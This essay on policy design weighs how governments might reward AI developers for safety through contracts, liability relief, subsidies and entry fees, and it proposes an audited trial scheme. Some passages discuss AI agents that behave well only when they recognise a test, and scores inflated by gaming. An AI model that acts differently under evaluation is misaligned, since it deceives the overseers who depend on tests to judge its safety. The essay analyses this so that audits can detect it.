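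The Pentagon may not want the same thing as a civilian safety agency. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool isn't necessarily unsafe, since a military analyst has good reasons to ask about weapons. But a score that rewards refusals would count against the product the largest buyer wants. A score for not deleting files or leaking data would suit both kinds of buyer better.

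Developers also have to believe that a good score will help them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over its contract. A California judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Whoever is right, other developers may conclude that a high safety score won't protect their federal sales if they have a dispute with the government.

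### A pass mark or a graded score

Suppose an agency has up to $10 million to spend on an AI agent. Developer A bids $9 million and its agent fails 4% of safety tests. Developer B bids $9.5 million and its agent fails 1%. The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Winner | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% failures, then lowest price | A | B gains nothing from being safer |
| At most 3% failures, then lowest price | B | With no qualified rival, B could have charged $10 million |
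| Add $200,000 to each bid per percentage point of failures | B, by $9.7 million to $9.8 million | A small error in the score can change the winner |

The graded rule rewards B's extra safety, but it relies on an accurate test. If the test has 500 tasks, B should fail five on average. About 13% of the time it will fail eight or more by chance, and A will win if its score is 4%. A longer test or broad bands would reduce this problem. An agency could combine the two approaches by excluding any agent with a failure rate above 5% and then giving a modest price advantage to those below 2%.

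A pass mark also gives vendors more reason to dispute its wording, because it decides who can sell at all. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a proposed federal contract clause. One complaint was that the clause could exclude open-source AI.

### Liability relief is worth most to careless developers

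Legal protection could be worth far more to a developer than a contract, but nobody knows how much. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also warned that the limits on liability in its contracts may not hold up. Protection from paying for a $10 billion accident is worth $10 million a year if the accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and $200 million a year if the chance is 1 in 50. A government may want to keep the reward small because developers can game the test, but it can't tell whether the reward is small without knowing the chance of an accident.

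Legal protection is also close to all-or-nothing. A state can pay a college 2% more for slightly better results, but a legal defence usually either defeats a claim or doesn't. Lawmakers can limit which claims the defence covers, as in some of Ball's versions. Within those limits, a developer that barely passes gets the same protection as one that is far safer, and one that barely fails gets none.

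A bigger problem is that careless developers have the most to gain. Suppose two developers each face lawsuits worth $100 million a year. Without a certificate, the careful one expects to lose 10% of that and the careless one 60%. Suppose also that the certifier can't tell them apart and certifies both. With invented but plausible figures for each kind of protection, their expected costs are:

| Effect of the certificate | Careful developer pays | Careless developer pays | Value of certificate to careful developer | Value to careless developer | Saving from being careful |
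|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $10m | $60m | – | – | $50m |
| Evidence that a court may weigh | $8m | $56m | $2m | $4m | $48m |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | $3m | $40m | $7m | $20m | $37m |
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | $10m | $60m | $0 |

Full immunity is worth six times as much to the careless developer as to the careful one, and it removes the financial incentive to be careful. The weaker protections offer a smaller reward but preserve most of that incentive. A certifier could avoid the problem only if its tests reliably excluded careless developers.

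Mistakes are also harder to correct in time with liability relief. A state that finds out a college inflated its results can pay it less next year, whereas legal protection matters only after someone has been hurt. A certifier might discover the danger earlier and withdraw the certificate, but for a rare failure the first convincing evidence may be the accident. If the developer was certified at the time, full immunity leaves the victims to bear the losses from the certifier's mistake. A presumption, or a certificate that counts only as evidence, still lets them use what emerged after the accident to prove carelessness.

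### Paying for safety work or for scores

A subsidy is the easiest reward to keep small, but it is also small next to what developers spend. Associated Press reports that Anthropic is due to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the next 12 months, so a $70 million grant would be 0.1% of that. Such a grant wouldn't change the company's overall direction, but it could pay for a safety project that the company would otherwise skip, as in Tsoy's model.

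If the government pays for safety work, it has to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and the government offers to refund 20% of safety spending. The developer raises its real safety spending to $105 million and relabels $15 million of ordinary product testing as safety work. It then reports $120 million and collects $24 million from taxpayers for $5 million of extra safety work.

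The government could instead refund 20% of any spending above last year's $100 million. It would then pay only $4 million, though most of that would still be for relabelled work. It could also fund named projects instead of giving general refunds, such as a system that monitors what the developer's agents do. An auditor can check whether the system exists and catches planted examples of bad behaviour.

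Paying for scores avoids arguments about what counts as safety work, and a project that fails earns nothing. But the government may pay for gaming, luck or progress that would have happened anyway. Paying for work makes most sense when there is good evidence that the work prevents harm, as there is for vaccination but for few AI safety methods. A subsidy could also favour work that helps other companies, such as published tools and methods, because developers have the least reason to pay for it themselves.

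A minimum standard could replace the subsidy or come with it. In the model, minimum standards raise investment in safety, but Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one customer, a weak safety rule could make safety worse. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's lack of competition between the businesses that use the AI. Neither result has been checked against real developers.

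### Making unsafe developers stay away

Any test will pass some unsafe models and fail some safe ones. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove under what conditions a regulator can solve this problem with a fee. In their model, the developer knows how its AI system behaves, but the regulator sees only test results. The developer pays a fee C to enter the market and can then earn up to R, depending on its results. The regulator wants compliant developers to expect to earn more than C and non-compliant ones to expect no more than C, so that only compliant developers choose to enter.

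In the simplest version, a developer earns R if it passes and nothing if it fails. If its chance of passing is q, it expects to earn qR, so it should enter only if q is greater than C/R. Take again the test of 500 tasks that allows at most five failures, and suppose that a compliant model is one with a true failure rate below 1%. A model at exactly 1% passes 62% of the time. The regulator should therefore set the fee at 62% of the reward, or $6.2 million for a reward of $10 million:

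| True failure rate | Compliant? | Chance of passing | Expected gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Yes | 96% | +$3.4m |
| 0.8% | Yes | 79% | +$1.7m |
| 1.0% | No, just | 62% | $0 |
| 1.2% | No | 45% | −$1.7m |
| 2.0% | No | 7% | −$5.5m |

The test still makes mistakes, but a developer that expects to lose money won't take it.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which this can work. Any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant, and the set of non-compliant results must include its own boundary. To see why the first condition is needed, suppose that a developer sends half its requests to model A and half to model B, and that its payment depends on one test question. Its expected payment is the average of A's and B's. If A and B both break the rules but the mixture complies, the mixture has to earn more than the fee. At least one of A and B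 must then also earn more than the fee, so a non-compliant developer will enter.

A limit on an average failure rate meets the condition, because a mixture of two models that each fail at least 1% of the time also fails at least 1% of the time. A checklist usually doesn't meet the condition, such as one that requires a model to have a true failure rate below 1% both for leaking data and for deleting files. Suppose each is measured by a separate 500-task test, and the developer gets $10 million if the model passes both.

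- Model C fails 0.9% of tasks on each test, so it complies. It has a 70% chance of passing each test but only a 49% chance of passing both. It expects to earn $4.9 million, less than the $6.2 million fee, so its developer stays out.
- Model D fails 1.1% on the first test and never fails the second, so it doesn't comply. It has a 53% chance of passing both and expects to earn $5.3 million.

If the regulator cuts the fee to $4.8 million to attract C, it also attracts D. A better payment rule could reduce these mistakes but not remove them all. The regulator can accept that some compliant developers will stay out, or replace the checklist with a weighted average. An average would let a perfect record on one danger make up for a poor record on another. That might be acceptable if both dangers are kinds of office error, but not if one is help with biological weapons.

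Singh and colleagues tried the method on software that identifies birds in photographs, but nobody has tried it with frontier developers. The regulator wanted to discourage relying on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, which one version did often and the other did less. With a fee of 15 and a maximum reward of 250, the better version's earnings rose to the maximum as the number of tests grew, while the worse one couldn't recover its fee.

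The proof depends on some strong assumptions:

- Developers know how often their models fail and act on expected profit.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would count as compliant.
- A developer pays the full fee for every attempt. With three attempts for one fee, a model that fails 1.2% of the time would pass 83% of the time, and its developer would expect to gain $2.1 million.
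- The regulator knows how much the reward is worth to developers.

The last assumption suits subsidies much better than liability relief. In the earlier example, full immunity was worth $10 million to the careful developer and $60 million to the careless one. If the careless developer had a 45% chance of passing, it would expect to gain $27 million, so a $6.2 million fee wouldn't deter it.

Singh and colleagues also assume that a developer must pay the fee to enter the market. Under a voluntary reward, an unsafe developer that does not take part loses only the reward and can keep selling its model.

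### One scheme with three possible rewards

Suppose a government wants safer AI agents for office work. It lists 20 things an agent should not do, such as leaking private data or paying a fraudulent invoice. It then sets these rules for a five-year trial:

1. An agent must fail no more than 1% of 5,000 test tasks, and its developer must keep logs of what it does in use. The developer pays a fee for each attempt.
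2. Evaluators draw the tasks from a secret pool, replace many of them each year, and test agents both alone and in teams. Developers know the 20 dangers but not the tasks.
3. Agents that fail less than 0.5% of the tasks earn a slightly larger reward than those that fail between 0.5% and 1%.
4. Over the next two years, auditors check 20,000 randomly chosen tasks from the agent's real work. A true failure rate of 1% would produce about 200 failures. If the auditors find 250 or more, which is very unlikely to be bad luck, the developer loses its reward.
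5. The government publishes a plan for measuring the scheme's effects before it pays anyone.

The fourth rule uses random checks because a penalty based on self-reported incidents would punish honest developers. Customers would have to agree to let auditors see the logs, which is easiest when the customer is the government.

| Feature | Contract | Liability relief | Subsidy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
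| Minimum standard | Required to bid | Required for a presumption of reasonable care | Required to apply | Tested in public funding; job-training agencies gamed pass marks |
| Fee for each attempt | Based on likely profit | Hard to set, because the reward's value is unknown | Based on the payment | Untested with AI developers; supported by theory |
| Secret, changing tests | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all | Untested as a payment rule; surprise re-checks tested elsewhere, as part of the Gujarat package |
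| Small graded reward | Agency treats the bid as 1% or 2% cheaper | Presumption covers claims up to $5m or $10m | $2m or $4m | Tested in public funding; weak effects in colleges |
| Repayment | Agency holds back 5% of the price for two years | Court disregards the certificate | Government pays half now and half after two years | Untested; payment only after results tested in foreign aid |
| Planned evaluation | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all | Randomized trial tested elsewhere, in Gujarat; the design below is untested |

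The subsidy fits these rules best, because the government can choose its exact size and withhold part of it. A contract works nearly as well if agencies buy enough to make developers care. Liability relief fits worst, because nobody can repay it and even the small version here could make it harder for a victim to win a lawsuit.

To evaluate the scheme with only a few developers, the government could randomize the dangers instead of the companies. It would pick ten of the 20 at random to count towards the reward, measure all 20, and check the logs for all 20 as well. Suppose the average failure rates change like this over two years:

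| | Before | After, rewarded dangers | After, other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Real work, from the logs | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

On the tests, the reward seems to have cut failures by an extra 0.8 percentage points. In real work the extra cut was only 0.1 points, so most of the apparent benefit probably came from gaming or from agents that behave better when tested. If the extra cut in the logs had also been 0.8 points, the reward would have made the agents safer against those ten dangers. The government should also check whether failures rose for the other ten dangers, since developers might have moved staff away from them.

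This design gives researchers 20 dangers to compare instead of six companies, though one improvement in training could affect several dangers. The government would also have to keep the payments fixed until the trial ends, which Texas failed to do with its college bonuses.
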